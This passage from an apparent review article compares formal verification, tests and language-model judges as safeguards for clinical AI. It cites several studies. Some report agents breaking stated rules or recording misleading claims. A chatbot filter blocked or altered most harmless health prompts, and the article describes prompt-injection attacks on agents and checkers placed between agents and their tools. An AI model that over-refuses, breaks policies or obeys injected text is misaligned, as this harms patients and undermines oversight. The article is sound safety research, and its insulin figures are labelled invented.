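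Random testing missed 43 violations, of which 27 were realistic faults across several visits and 16 belonged to the stress tier. It missed no realistic faults within a single visit.

The team chose the limit of 1,000 tests, and that choice strongly affects this comparison. Running 1,000 tests took 4 milliseconds on average. In the 5.9 seconds that GPT-5.5 spent on an item, the same program could have run about 1.5 million tests and would almost certainly have found even the eight-visit sequence in the table. It would probably still have missed a twelve-visit sequence, which has a probability of about 1 in 17 million.

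The preprint describes uniform random testing as current practice in quality assurance, but testers have better methods. They can concentrate on values next to each threshold, systematically cover every combination of a few conditions, or use a fuzzer, which keeps inputs that reach new parts of the program and varies them further. A fuzzer is especially suited to faults that span several visits because it can build a long sequence one event at a time. The team tested none of these methods, so the 43 missed violations are evidence against simple random sampling rather than against testing in general.

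### Proof as a different class of evidence

GPT-5.5 found as many violations as the verifier, so the Waymark team argues for the solver on the grounds that it returns a proof or a counterexample instead of a success rate. The team suggests sorting the safeguards around a clinical system by the kind of evidence they provide, from weakest to strongest: filters and judges, tests, runtime monitors, verified rules, and a small core of decisions with machine-checked proofs. Designers then have to choose which decisions to place in the provable layer.

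This distinction makes little difference for violations, because a concrete example that exposes a fault is conclusive whether a solver, a language model or a physician found it. GPT-5.5 gave such an example for every violation it reported, and each one exposed the fault when the team ran the rules on it.

The distinction matters for the 220 items without a violation, but at this size the team's exhaustive search proves that no violation exists, just as a solver would. The search code is also easier to trust because it runs the rules directly instead of translating them into formulas.

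Solvers should have an advantage on rules that have too many input combinations to enumerate, or that contain continuous doses and time intervals. CIV-Bench can't show this because it uses only Booleans, short lists of options and bounded whole numbers, which keep enumeration possible. A larger benchmark could plant violations with known examples and test whether Z3 still finds them in milliseconds. However, nobody could use enumeration to confirm independently that the other items have no violations.

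The evidence that the verifier's own code is correct is also a success rate. Its verdicts matched the enumeration on all 832 items, and every counterexample replayed correctly. The preprint gives a statistical upper bound of less than 1% on the verifier's rate of false-safe verdicts. The verifier and GPT-5.5 have the same reported confidence interval for detection, 99.4% to 100%, because the interval depends only on the counts.

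The bug that briefly made the verifier report timeouts as "holds" shows why this matters. A hospital that ran the faulty verifier on its own rules would have received a false assurance, with no answer key to reveal the error. The team acknowledges that the bug illustrates its own point about untested cases. It also discloses that a language model wrote the verification code under the team's direction, which makes an independent review of that code more valuable.

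The solver still has an advantage because its code is fixed, so engineers can inspect it, repair a fault once and rerun every proof. When a language-model judge makes an error on one rule set, engineers learn little about where the next error will be, and they cannot currently rule out further errors by inspecting its weights. A language model could narrow the gap by writing the formula itself and running Z3 on it. The evidence would then again be a proof that relies on a correct translation.

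The comparison doesn't extend to deployed guardrails, and the team describes its judge as an upper bound on what such products could do.

### What the hallucination theorems establish

Better models might make errors too rarely for any hospital to measure, which would greatly weaken the practical argument for a separate class of evidence. The preprint cites several theoretical results about language models to show that the gap will remain.

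The broadest result comes from Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, who proved that every language model gives wrong answers for some computable definition of the truth. They use diagonalisation, listing all possible yes-or-no questions and defining the true answer to each as the opposite of the model's answer. This truth is computable because anyone can run the model and reverse its answer, and the model is wrong on every question.

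The construction is valid, but the resulting "truth" need not have anything to do with medicine. The same construction works against any program that always answers yes or no, including one built around Z3. A solver avoids the problem by limiting its guarantee to certain formulas and returning "unknown" when it can't decide. According to the preprint, the theorem allows error-free answers on restricted classes of problems. Finite rule sets are such a class, so the theorem doesn't prevent a language model from judging all of them correctly.

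Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated model, one whose confidence matches how often it is right, must hallucinate at a rate at least as high as the share of facts that occurred only once in its training data. For example, if a birthday appears in only one document, the model has little basis for distinguishing it from other plausible dates.

The preprint applies this to patient records, where a current medication or an earlier drug reaction is by nature a rare fact. The application is doubtful because clinical software normally includes the record in the model's input. The model can still misread or overlook an entry, but that differs from failing to recall something it saw once in training. The judges in CIV-Bench didn't need to recall any patient facts, since each prompt contained the complete rules.

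A later paper by Kalai and colleagues is about how benchmarks reward guessing. If a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model that is only 30% sure gains 0.3 points on average by guessing. Developers who train for such benchmarks therefore encourage confident errors. This explains why models abstain too rarely, but it isn't evidence of a permanent limit, because the scoring could change.

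The results most relevant to rule checking concern the depth of reasoning. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, however large, can't solve certain problems with many dependent steps if it must answer immediately. Writing out intermediate steps relaxes this limit, but a bounded number of steps doesn't remove it. Qwen3-8B's results are loosely consistent with such a limit. It found every violation up to depth four, 95.2% at depth six and 78.6% at depth twelve. GPT-5.5 found every violation at every depth, so any such limit for that model must lie beyond the depths the benchmark tests.

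The Waymark team says that these theorems describe worst cases and don't predict average performance, so GPT-5.5's perfect score doesn't contradict them. The theorems support the claim that nobody can guarantee a language model's answers in general. To decide whether a proof is worth the extra work, a hospital would need to know how often a strong model will misjudge its rules, and the theorems don't provide an estimate of that rate.

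### The CITE trial and the number of alerts

None of these experiments measured what happens when clinicians use verified rules, and according to the preprint, the method has not been demonstrated on a live system. Sanjay Basu, who led the work on CIV-Bench, is also the principal investigator of a Waymark-sponsored clinical trial of a different kind of safeguard. UCSF's *A Randomized Controlled Trial of CITE* describes a tool that checks AI-written care plans against a fixed collection of medical evidence. The tool flags hazards, such as a drug that conflicts with the patient's allergy or laboratory results, and attaches a quotation from the evidence. The description mentions retrieval and verification but no solver or formal proof.

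In the planned trial, 240 Medicaid patients will be assigned to care without AI, to an AI-written plan with ordinary guardrails, or to the same kind of plan with CITE added. Clinicians who don't know each patient's group will judge how accurately CITE flags hazards. The trial will also measure how many flags clinicians receive and accept. According to the entry, such hazards are too rare for a trial of this size to show whether CITE reduces them. In August 2026 the trial was not yet accepting patients.

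An earlier trial, which UCSF mentions in the same entry, tested a general collection of fixed rules. The rules produced roughly 30 or more flags per visit, and the trial had null results. A proof of safety would not have prevented this, because a rule set that flags every prescription satisfies the property "every dangerous prescription gets a flag". Software that never sends a feverish infant home also satisfies the discharge property.

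Engineers can also add properties that require the rules to let certain patients go home, for example an infant older than 21 days with five normal findings. This excludes the least useful rule sets, but the number of alerts per visit also depends on how common each condition is among the clinic's patients, which a solver can't derive from the rules.

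## Rules for clinical agents and mental-health chatbots

The rules in CIV-Bench produce recommendations, and a clinician decides what to do with them. A language model working as an agent can act on its own by calling tools, which are functions that query a patient's record, order a drug or file a report. Software placed between the agent and its tools can check each call before it runs and block any that breaks a rule.

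Like the metformin order, a tool call is already structured data, so it needs little translation. The check has to come before the action because a false entry stays in the record and other people rely on it, whereas a reader can discard a wrong answer.

### VeriGuard

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, describe a system from Google in which a language model writes the checking code and a program verifier proves it correct. Take an invented request: "Nurses may read laboratory results but not billing records." VeriGuard handles it in five steps:

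1. A language model reads the request and a description of the agent. It writes a Python function that takes a few arguments, here the user's role and the requested table, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. It also writes constraints that the function must satisfy.
2. The model looks for ambiguities, such as whether student nurses count as nurses, and the user resolves them. If no user is available, the system picks the most plausible reading itself.
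3. The model generates ordinary software tests and corrects the function when it fails them.
4. Nagini, a verifier for Python programs that relies on an SMT solver, tries to prove that the function satisfies the constraints. If the proof fails, the error goes back to the language model for another attempt.
5. After deployment, the function checks each action that the agent proposes.

The constraints take the form of a Hoare triple, which states that if one condition holds before a program runs, another holds afterwards:

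{the role is on the hospital's list} policy {if the result is "allow", the role may read the table}

The heavy computation happens before deployment, and the check at run time is a short Python function. But another language model has to supply the function's arguments, the role and the table, by reading the agent's input, output and context.

The healthcare test, EICU-AC, involves an agent that answers questions using 10 databases of intensive-care patients. Each user role may see only certain databases and certain kinds of information in them, and the guardrail must deny any question whose answer needs forbidden data. In the table, recall is the share of forbidden questions that a method denied, and precision is the share of its denials that were correct.

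| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriGuard with GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GuardAgent with GPT-4 | 98.7% | 100% | 97.5% |
| AGrail with GPT-4o | 97.8% | 97.5% | 98.1% |
| AgentMonitor with GPT-4o | 82.3% | 98.2% | 66.7% |
| Hard-coded rules | 81.0% | 76.6% | 90.7% |
| LLaMA-Guard 3 | 48.7% | not given | not given |

VeriGuard also scored 100% with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Miculicich and colleagues copied the other methods' figures from earlier papers instead of rerunning the methods. The closest competitor, GuardAgent, also turns safety rules into code but doesn't prove anything about that code. It scored within 1.3 percentage points of VeriGuard with an older model, so this comparison gives little evidence that the proof explains VeriGuard's score.

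Another experiment measured what each step contributes, using Agent Security Bench, a set of attacks on agents in fields such as finance and commerce. Many of the attacks hide instructions in the text an agent reads. Without a defence, about half of the attacks succeeded. The first draft of the policy reduced this to 10%, and the rate had reached 0% before the formal verification step. Verification therefore had no attacks left to stop on this benchmark, although the proof still excludes errors that the tests didn't trigger. A language-model judge that received the same information as VeriGuard also stopped every attack.

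VeriGuard let agents complete more legitimate tasks than the judge did, 63.3% compared with 40.2% when both used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Much of that difference may come from how the system responds to a violation. With the same verified policies, agents completed 0% of tasks when a violation ended the whole task, and 44.6% when the system blocked only the offending tool call. VeriGuard reached 63.3% by also telling the agent which policy it had violated and having it make a new plan. When the system only sent this message and blocked nothing, 11.9% of attacks succeeded.

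The language model that fills in the arguments is a weak point. Suppose a nurse writes, "I'm covering for Dr Osei tonight, please open the billing records." If the model extracts the role "physician", and physicians may read those records, the verified function applies its rule correctly but allows a request that should have been denied. A hospital can prevent this error by taking the role from the login system, which no message can change. The constraints are another weak point, because a language model writes them too. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is only as sound as the user's check that the constraints say what the user meant.

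### Requirements that code can enforce

Developers can also write these checks by hand. In an April 2026 preprint, *Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents*, Hong, She and colleagues examined how far such checks could go. They later revised it as *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026). They use "symbolic guardrail" to mean ordinary program code, rather than a language model, that accepts or rejects an action.

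They began with benchmarks for agent safety and security. They searched papers from January 2022 to March 2026 and found 413 candidates. GPT-5-nano screened the titles and abstracts, the team inspected the remaining 301 papers, and 80 benchmarks met the criteria. Of these, 49 gave the agent no safety instructions. Another 19 stated only a goal, such as "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill", without defining "unsafe". These 68 are the 85% that lack concrete policies. Seven benchmarks had requirements that someone could check against the agent's actions, and the team couldn't classify the other five.

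Without a written policy, even a benchmark's designers can expect inconsistent behavior from an agent. In one task from a benchmark for sales software, the agent must refuse to say whether a potential customer counts as "qualified" based on recent discussions, because answering would violate privacy. In another task, it must answer almost the same question. Hong and colleagues could not write a rule that fitted both tasks.

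They then took two benchmarks with concrete policies, one for an airline's customer service and one for a voice assistant in a car. To cover a field with higher stakes they added MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for electronic medical records. After removing sentences that were not requirements on the agent, they judged how many of the rest code could enforce:

| Benchmark | Requirements | Enforceable by code |
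|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (airline) | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| CAR-bench (car assistant) | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| MedAgentBench (medical records) | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) |

The medical share is the lowest and the least certain. MedAgentBench had no safety policy, so GPT-5.2 wrote one, and an automated hazard analysis added more requirements. No medical expert took part. The 60% therefore applies to an automatically generated policy, and a hospital's own policy could differ considerably.

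Nearly all the enforceable requirements need only simple code. For example, the code checks that a ticket belongs to the person asking before cancelling it, and refuses to cancel a booking if the passenger has already flown part of it. Before running a sensitive action, it shows the user a fixed confirmation message instead of relying on the agent to ask. Five requirements, all from the medical policy, need more complex methods that track the order of events or the flow of information. Even these can be easy to state. For example, the agent may use no other tool until the user has logged in.

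Other requirements concern the content or manner of what an agent writes, so they depend on the meaning of free text. A medical assistant, for example, should stay neutral and avoid offering medical judgement. An airline agent should give no information that neither the user nor a tool has supplied, and should not offer compensation unless the customer "explicitly asks for it".

Developers can sometimes make a requirement enforceable by software by changing it. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". That rule is easy to enforce, but it also blocks the tool for a customer who writes "I want my money back". A clinic could similarly replace "renew this painkiller only if the patient is still in pain" with "renew it only if the record contains a pain score from the last 30 days". The software can then enforce the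 rule every time, but a patient whose pain is recorded only in a doctor's free-text note will not get the renewal.

### Zero violations on MedAgentBench

Hong and colleagues ran GPT-5 as the agent on the 300 original MedAgentBench tasks, with the full policy in its instructions. They also wrote 50 adversarial tasks, in which a simulated user tries to get the agent to break a rule.

| Tools given to the agent | Tasks with a violation | Tasks completed | Adversarial tasks with a violation |
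|---|---|---|---|
| General web requests | 39.0% | 64% | 78% |
| Eight specific tools | 23.0% | 59% | 62% |
| The same eight tools with guardrails | 0% | 67% | 0% |

In this table, GPT-5 without guardrails broke at least one rule in about a quarter of ordinary tasks, even though it had been given the rules and well-designed tools. Some of these violations may be less serious than they sound, because the team also counted cases where the agent could not supply the information needed for a check. Better models reduce violations but don't eliminate them. On the airline tasks, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 lowered the rate from 52% to 20%.

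The violation rates are zero by construction because the same code blocks violations and counts them. The guardrails cover only 23 of the 57 medical requirements. Code could enforce ten of the others, but Hong and colleagues left them out because they require medical knowledge, such as the right dosage unit for each drug. An order for 50 milligrams instead of 50 micrograms could therefore go through without changing the 0% violation rate.

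The agents with guardrails completed slightly more tasks. The increase from 59% to 67% was statistically significant, but the difference from the 64% with general web requests was not. The team attributes the increase to the error messages that blocked calls return, which name the broken rule and which the agent uses to try again. Naming the violated requirement also helped a language model correct its answers to the haemodialysis questions.

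### Eleven rules in a radiology workflow

A rule can hold every time and still prevent little harm, so a better test compares the agent's work with a standard that the rules don't define. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test from the Charité hospital in Berlin. The agents carried out three kinds of task in a simulated radiology department: recording whether someone had communicated a finding, preparing the radiology section for a meeting about a cancer patient, and updating the status of a recommended follow-up.

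The team invented 48 cases. For 43 of them, it also wrote a second version in which one document contains a plausible but misleading statement. For example, a letter from another hospital puts a collapsed lung on the wrong side. Six language models each worked through all 91 versions under three levels of protection, for a total of 1,638 runs. Three radiologists defined in advance what each entry had to contain and what it must not contain. An error counted as high-severity if it could immediately affect the patient's care.

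| Protection | Runs with a high-severity error | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% | 60.1% |
| Permissions and 11 rules | 16.7% | 63.4% |
| Permissions, rules and a language-model checker | 13.2% | 64.9% |

The rules are simple look-ups that don't need a solver. They check that a cited document exists, belongs to the same patient and examination, and is the current version. If the agent claims that a doctor has finalised a report or passed on a finding, the record must contain the corresponding entry.

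In one run, a scan showed an unexpected blood clot in the lung, and nobody had told the referring doctor. The agent recorded this correctly but also copied a different finding from the previous day's X-ray and marked that one as communicated. A reader might have thought that someone had already reported the scan results. A rule blocked the entry because the cited report belonged to another examination. The agent then removed the statement and asked for someone to report the clot.

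Such successes were too rare to change the overall result much. The rules lowered the error rate by 2.8 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a 6.1-point reduction to a 0.5-point increase, so they may have had no effect on average. The reduction was clearer in the versions without misleading statements, at 3.5 points (0.3 to 6.7). The rules and the checker together lowered the error rate by 6.2 points (3.0 to 9.5). These averages across the six models come from an exploratory analysis, and the effect was too small to establish for any single model. The choice of model mattered more, since the error rate with permissions only ranged from 7.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 27.1% for GLM-5.3.

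Enforcing the same rules more strictly wouldn't help with the remaining errors. Agents opened the misleading document in 83% of runs, both with and without a serious error. In the misleading versions, 58% of the seriously wrong statements cited that document. A look-up can confirm that the letter exists and concerns the right patient, but not which lung has collapsed. An SMT solver could prove that the 11 rules never let an uncited statement through, but a cited statement naming the wrong lung would still enter the record.

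The protections also blocked many correct actions. Of the 196 actions that the rules blocked, only 71 would have violated the reference standard. Half of the 125 unnecessary blocks came from one rule, which rejects any status claim for which the developers had defined no check. The developers could probably have found this gap in advance, with or without a solver, by confirming that some rule can approve each status the tools accept. With the checker added, 191 of 595 blocks were justified. Task success didn't fall, because the agents could revise a blocked action, but in a hospital many of these blocks might require a person's attention.

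The checker was Gemma-4-31B, a model small enough for the hospital to run itself. In a test with two of the agents, using the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead did not reduce errors further. Eminovic and colleagues suggest flagging statements that conflict with another source. This could be a rule ("if two documents name different sides, ask a radiologist"), but a language model would first have to extract the side from each document.

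### Four rules for a mental-health chatbot

In a conversation, almost every rule depends on an extraction step of this kind. A rule such as "if someone says they might harm themselves, give them a crisis line" is logically simple, but no database field records whether someone has said this.

Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, built a filter for the replies of mental-health chatbots. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology settled its four rules:

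- A reply must include a recognised crisis resource if the person is in crisis or the conversation concerns self-harm.
- It must refer the person to a licensed professional if the severity is moderate or higher.
- It must never give a dose or instructions for taking a medicine that it names.
- If the conversation concerns self-harm or disordered eating, it must not give a numerical target or affirm the behaviour.

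The filter represents each exchange by sixteen facts. Four of them are crisis signals, such as a mention of lethal means, and any one is enough to set the severity to "crisis". Writing s₁ to s₄ for these signals, h for a self-harm context and r for a recognised resource in the reply, the crisis rule is

(s₁ ∨ s₂ ∨ s₃ ∨ s₄ ∨ h) → r

Z3 proved seven properties of the rules before they were used. One property came from a clinician's decision that self-injury without suicidal intent should trigger the crisis rule but disordered eating should not. As with CIV-Bench, the rules are small enough to check without a solver, in this case by enumerating all 393,216 valid combinations of facts. When the filter runs, ordinary code evaluates the rules.

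The language model Llama-3.3-70B supplies fifteen of the sixteen facts by answering questions about the exchange. For the remaining fact, the software searches the reply for 988 or 911, the United States numbers for the crisis line and the emergency services. This search reliably finds the numbers, but it would also accept "There's no need to call 988", or a number that doesn't work in the user's country.

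Lyu and colleagues compared the filter with the same language model acting as a judge, which read the rules and decided directly:

| | Filter | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with a crisis number, wrongly marked as lacking one | 0 of 65 | 55 of 65 |
| False alarms on the crisis rule | 39 of 81 | 23 of 81 |
| Violations of the crisis rule missed | 2 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Replies blocked in a sample of harmless conversations | 22 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

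In 54 of the 55 cases where the judge erred on a reply that already had a number, the same model identified a crisis resource when asked only whether the reply contained one. It found the fact but didn't apply the rule to it. Separating the two tasks prevents this error. The filter nevertheless raised more false alarms according to the clinicians' labels, and it blocked far more harmless conversations. Lyu and colleagues argue that a developer can find what to repair by tracing each verdict to a named rule and named facts, but they don't claim that the filter's verdicts are safer.

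### The cost of assuming the worst

Many of the unnecessary interventions occur because the filter uses the more dangerous value when the language model can't determine a fact, so an unclear crisis signal counts as a crisis. This matches the triage property in CIV-Bench, under which an unknown result must never lower a patient's urgency. Lyu and colleagues measured the policy's effect on 500 health-related prompts designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. Only 56 replies passed unchanged. The filter blocked 80 and added a referral to a professional to another 364, nearly all because it could not determine the person's level of distress or impairment.

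Treating every undetermined fact as harmless would have reduced the blocked replies from 80 to 24. Having a person check every exchange with an undetermined fact would have meant reviewing 431 of the 500. After seeing the measured drawbacks, the clinicians chose to keep the cautious setting, but the team says the filter is not ready for deployment.

The block rate rose from 6% to 16% after the team revised the rules and reworded the questions to the language model. Applying the new rules to the old facts changed only one of the 500 outcomes, so most of the increase came from the new wording. No proof about the rules could have predicted this, because the formulas do not include the wording.

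### What a proved rule inherits from a classifier

The filter examines one message and one reply, but people often reveal a risk gradually. Lyu and colleagues cite Yampaka and others (2026), who model a whole conversation as a sequence of states and use model checking to test it against ethical safety requirements. These requirements come from experts' classifications of risk. This approach suits duties that involve time, such as escalating after someone has stated a risk.

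In an invented version, a classifier reads every message. Write d for "the classifier detects a risk", r for "the person has stated a risk" and e for "the software escalates to a human". With the symbols for "at every step" (□) and "at the next step" (○), a model checker can prove

□(d → ○e)

for conversations of any length. The duty that matters to the person is

□(r → ○e)

Getting from one to the other requires the classifier to detect every stated risk, or □(r → d). Nobody can currently prove this, for the same reasons that a chatbot's network is hard to verify, so developers can only measure how often the classifier detects a stated risk.

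Suppose that 100 of 10,000 messages state a risk, and that the classifier detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| States a risk | 90 | 10 |
| Doesn't state a risk | 495 | 9,405 |

The software escalates all 585 flagged messages, as proved. Ten people who stated a risk get an ordinary reply because the classifier did not flag their messages. The proved property still holds in every conversation, since d was false in those ten cases. A stated risk leads to escalation 90% of the time, which is the classifier's detection rate.

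If the escalation code were unverified and failed for one flagged message in a hundred, the chance of escalation would be 0.90 × 0.99, or 89.1%. Verifying the code would therefore help about one more person in a hundred, while raising the detection rate to 95% would help five. The proof may still be worth having because it takes little work and because a fault in the rules, such as another rule that always overrides the escalation, could affect every person in the same situation.

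Real detection rates may be lower than 90%. After the revision, the crisis signals in Lyu and colleagues' filter had a sensitivity of 83.3% and a specificity of 60.5% against the clinicians' labels. The sensitivity appears to be based on catching 15 of 18 messages, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 94%. The labels are also uncertain, since the two clinicians gave the same answer for 80 of 94 items when judging whether the crisis rule applied.

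Longer conversations change these numbers in both directions. Suppose the software keeps every flag the classifier raises, just as CIV-Bench requires an obligation to persist across visits. When someone states a risk in three messages, a classifier with a 90% detection rate would miss all three only once in a thousand cases if its errors were independent. They are unlikely to be independent, because a person who only hints at a risk in one message will probably do the same in the next.

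False alarms accumulate in the same way. If 5% of harmless messages are flagged by mistake and the errors are independent, 64% of harmless conversations would have a flag by the twentieth message. The software therefore needs a rule for removing the flag once the danger has passed, and a classifier or a person has to judge whether it has.

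## How far a proof can reach: the guaranteed safe AI proposal and its critics

The escalation rule in that example holds for every message the classifier flags, but the duty it is meant to fulfill depends on what a person has said. Some researchers want the formulas to describe the person and any other part of the world that matters. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a plan with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how a system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier guarantees that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is right. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

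Proponents of guaranteed safe AI argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful system. Testers spent months on ChatGPT, for example, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Proponents also draw a comparison with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the use of models, but engineers achieved a low failure rate, not a proof that no bridge would fall.

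Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further in *Provably safe systems*, calling proof the only way to guarantee control of artificial general intelligence, AI that could match or surpass people across intellectual tasks. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem, and that simple hardware can check any proof it produces. They propose devices that act only after such a check. An insulin pump built this way would not deliver a dose that arrived without a proof, even if the dose came from a neural network that nobody understands.

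Tegmark and Omohundro also helped write the 2024 paper, which is more cautious. It recommends a mixture of methods, including tests, and acknowledges that there may be other ways to get a guarantee.

A proof checker would indeed stop a false proof. Whether that protects the patient depends on what the theorem is about.

### An insulin dose

Here is an invented example, with numbers that are not medical guidance. A program recommends insulin before a meal. It allows one unit for every 10 grams of carbohydrate and one for every 50 mg/dL by which blood glucose exceeds 120, subtracts insulin still active from earlier doses, and never goes below 0 or above 10 units:

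dose = min(10, max(0, c/10 + (g − 120)/50 − a))

Here c is the carbohydrate in grams, g is the current glucose and a is the active insulin. The formula takes the smaller of 10 and another number, so a solver can prove that the dose stays within the limit for all values of c, g and a without using any facts about diabetes.

"The patient's glucose will not fall below 70" is a statement about an outcome, so it needs a world model. A very simple one gives the glucose after the meal as

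G = g + 5c − s × (dose + a)

Each gram of carbohydrate raises glucose by 5 mg/dL, and each unit of insulin lowers it by s. For a patient with a glucose of 170, a 60-gram meal and no active insulin, the program recommends 7 units. If s is 50, the patient's glucose ends at 170 + 300 − 350 = 120, which is the target.

If the patient is more sensitive to insulin and s is 60, the same dose leads to a glucose of 50, which is dangerously low. The recommended 7 units are still below the limit of 10, so the first property holds even though the dose harms the patient.

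### Levels of assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part of a system by how much safety it would provide if it worked. Some of the levels are:

| Part | Level | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| World model | 0 | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data |
| | 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| | 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| | 5 | None needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
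| Specification | 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI system |
| | 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties |
| | 7 | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 1 | Improvised tests |
| | 4 | Automated tests that adapt to the system's responses |
| | 9 | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, including a proof that it is zero |
| | 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

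A strong guarantee requires a verifier at level 8 or above. The dose limit scores well on these scales because it is a modest requirement. It holds in every possible world (level 5), a person can write it by hand (level 3), and a solver can prove it (level 9). A language-model judge that reads a written policy has only a level 2 specification.

The glucose property can also have a level 9 proof. But the equation for G would reach level 3 as a world model only if it expressed its uncertainty and experts had audited it, and a level 9 proof is of little use if the equation is wrong.

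### Bodies and behaviour

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, answers its critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She names Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the two most substantive critiques. Dickson's central objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and nobody has a complete set of rules for physics, chemistry or biology.

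The 2024 paper's medical example shows the difficulty. For an agent that diagnoses diseases and recommends treatment, it lists "a model of the human body" and a model of environmental factors as the world model, but doesn't explain how to build them. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says one biological proposal would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

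That is too pessimistic for insulin. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a world model needs only enough detail for the property in question, so an equation for glucose doesn't have to describe every cell. Where the details are unknown, they recommend conservative bounds that cover everything that could plausibly happen. If s could be anywhere from 40 to 60, the solver checks the whole range. The patient above then stays at 70 or higher with any dose up to 6.6 units. The drawback is that 6.6 units would leave a less sensitive patient, with an s of 40, at a glucose of 206.

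Behaviour is harder to bound, because the patient may inject the insulin and then not eat the meal. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by a set of possible behaviours and proving the property for every behaviour in it, without predicting which one will occur. If the set includes eating nothing, the largest safe dose drops to 1.6 units. A patient with an s of 50 who takes that dose and eats the whole meal ends at 390, which is far too high.

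A critic commenting on Ammann's reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, calls the hope for useful bounds of this kind "risible". The insulin example partly supports this, because the bound on eating makes the treatment nearly worthless, although the bound on s is useful. A manufacturer would probably assume that the patient eats the meal and print that assumption in the instructions, but then the proof would not cover a patient who doesn't eat it.

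For systems that talk to people, the set of behaviours is much larger. In the same discussion, someone asked for a sketch of how anyone could put sound bounds on human psychology. If the set for a mental-health chatbot included every possible reaction to a message, probably no message could be proved safe.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans must be able to predict the world. But good predictions don't require guaranteed bounds. An experienced nurse can choose insulin doses well without being able to state limits that a patient's response will never exceed.

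### Harm and its substitutes

A reading below 70 is itself a proxy for harm. A brief dip to 68 may do no damage, while a reading of 75 could be dangerous if the level is falling fast and the patient is driving. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is a vague concept with disputed cases. They also warn that a measure that normally tracks harm can stop doing so once a system optimises for it, a problem called Goodhart's law.

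The insulin program could satisfy "never below 70" by recommending no insulin, but the patient's glucose would then rise to 470. So the specification also needs an upper limit, say 180. No single dose meets both limits for every s between 40 and 60, because staying above 70 in the most sensitive case requires at most 6.6 units, while staying below 180 in the least sensitive case requires at least 7.3.

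From this result, the developers learn that they must either measure the patient's sensitivity more precisely or accept a wider range. The result also shows that choosing the specification means choosing between harms, in this case a small chance of fainting tonight and a somewhat higher chance of damaged eyes in twenty years. Which harm is worse can differ between a child, a pilot and someone in the last weeks of life.

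Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need a definition of their goal, so the problem isn't unique to theirs. That is fair, but unlike a doctor examining a particular patient, a verifier can't detect harm that hasn't been defined beforehand.

Language models could make specifications easier to write. The 2024 paper suggests using them to propose and criticise specifications, and to find cases where two versions differ. Hall and Eiers's system already finds such cases for dialysis requirements. Reviewing the specifications is no less work, though. In *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann observes that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people then have to audit with particular care.

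### Uncertain measurements

Even a perfect equation can give wrong predictions if its starting values are wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that a complete theory of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on the state of the patient's cells. For insulin dosing, the most important starting value is the patient's current glucose, which sensors measure with some error.

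The table shows which doses are certain to bring the patient to between 70 and 180, assuming that the patient eats the whole meal:

| What the model allows to vary | Guaranteed doses |
|---|---|
| Nothing (s = 50, reading exact) | 5.8 to 8.0 units |
| Reading off by up to 30 | 6.4 to 7.4 units |
| s between 45 and 55 | 6.5 to 7.2 units |
| s between 45 and 55, reading off by up to 30 | None |
| s between 40 and 60 | None |

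A safe dose exists under each of the smaller uncertainties alone, but not under all of them together. A real model would also include exercise, illness and meal timing.

One response is to accept a probability instead of a certainty. Dickson's essay claims that most proponents hope to guarantee a failure rate of 0%. Martinez Suñe replies that this misdescribes the proposal, because a specification can itself permit a small probability of harm. The 2024 paper gives a simple rule. If a system provably meets its specification within the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, then the system meets the specification in reality with probability at least

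(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose the model is wrong for at most one dose in 1,000, and the patient takes three doses a day. Over a year, n is 1,095, and the formula guarantees only a 33% chance that the model was right every time. Raising this to 99% would require an error rate of no more than about one dose in 109,000. The percentages are lower limits, and a wrong model doesn't always lead to a bad outcome.

The weak point is ε, because nobody can prove that a model of insulin is wrong for only one dose in 1,000. Researchers have to estimate the error rate from patient data, and the estimate applies to future patients only if they resemble the ones in the study. The guarantee therefore still depends on sampling, although the sampling now measures the model's errors rather than the program's.

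### The proof and the machine

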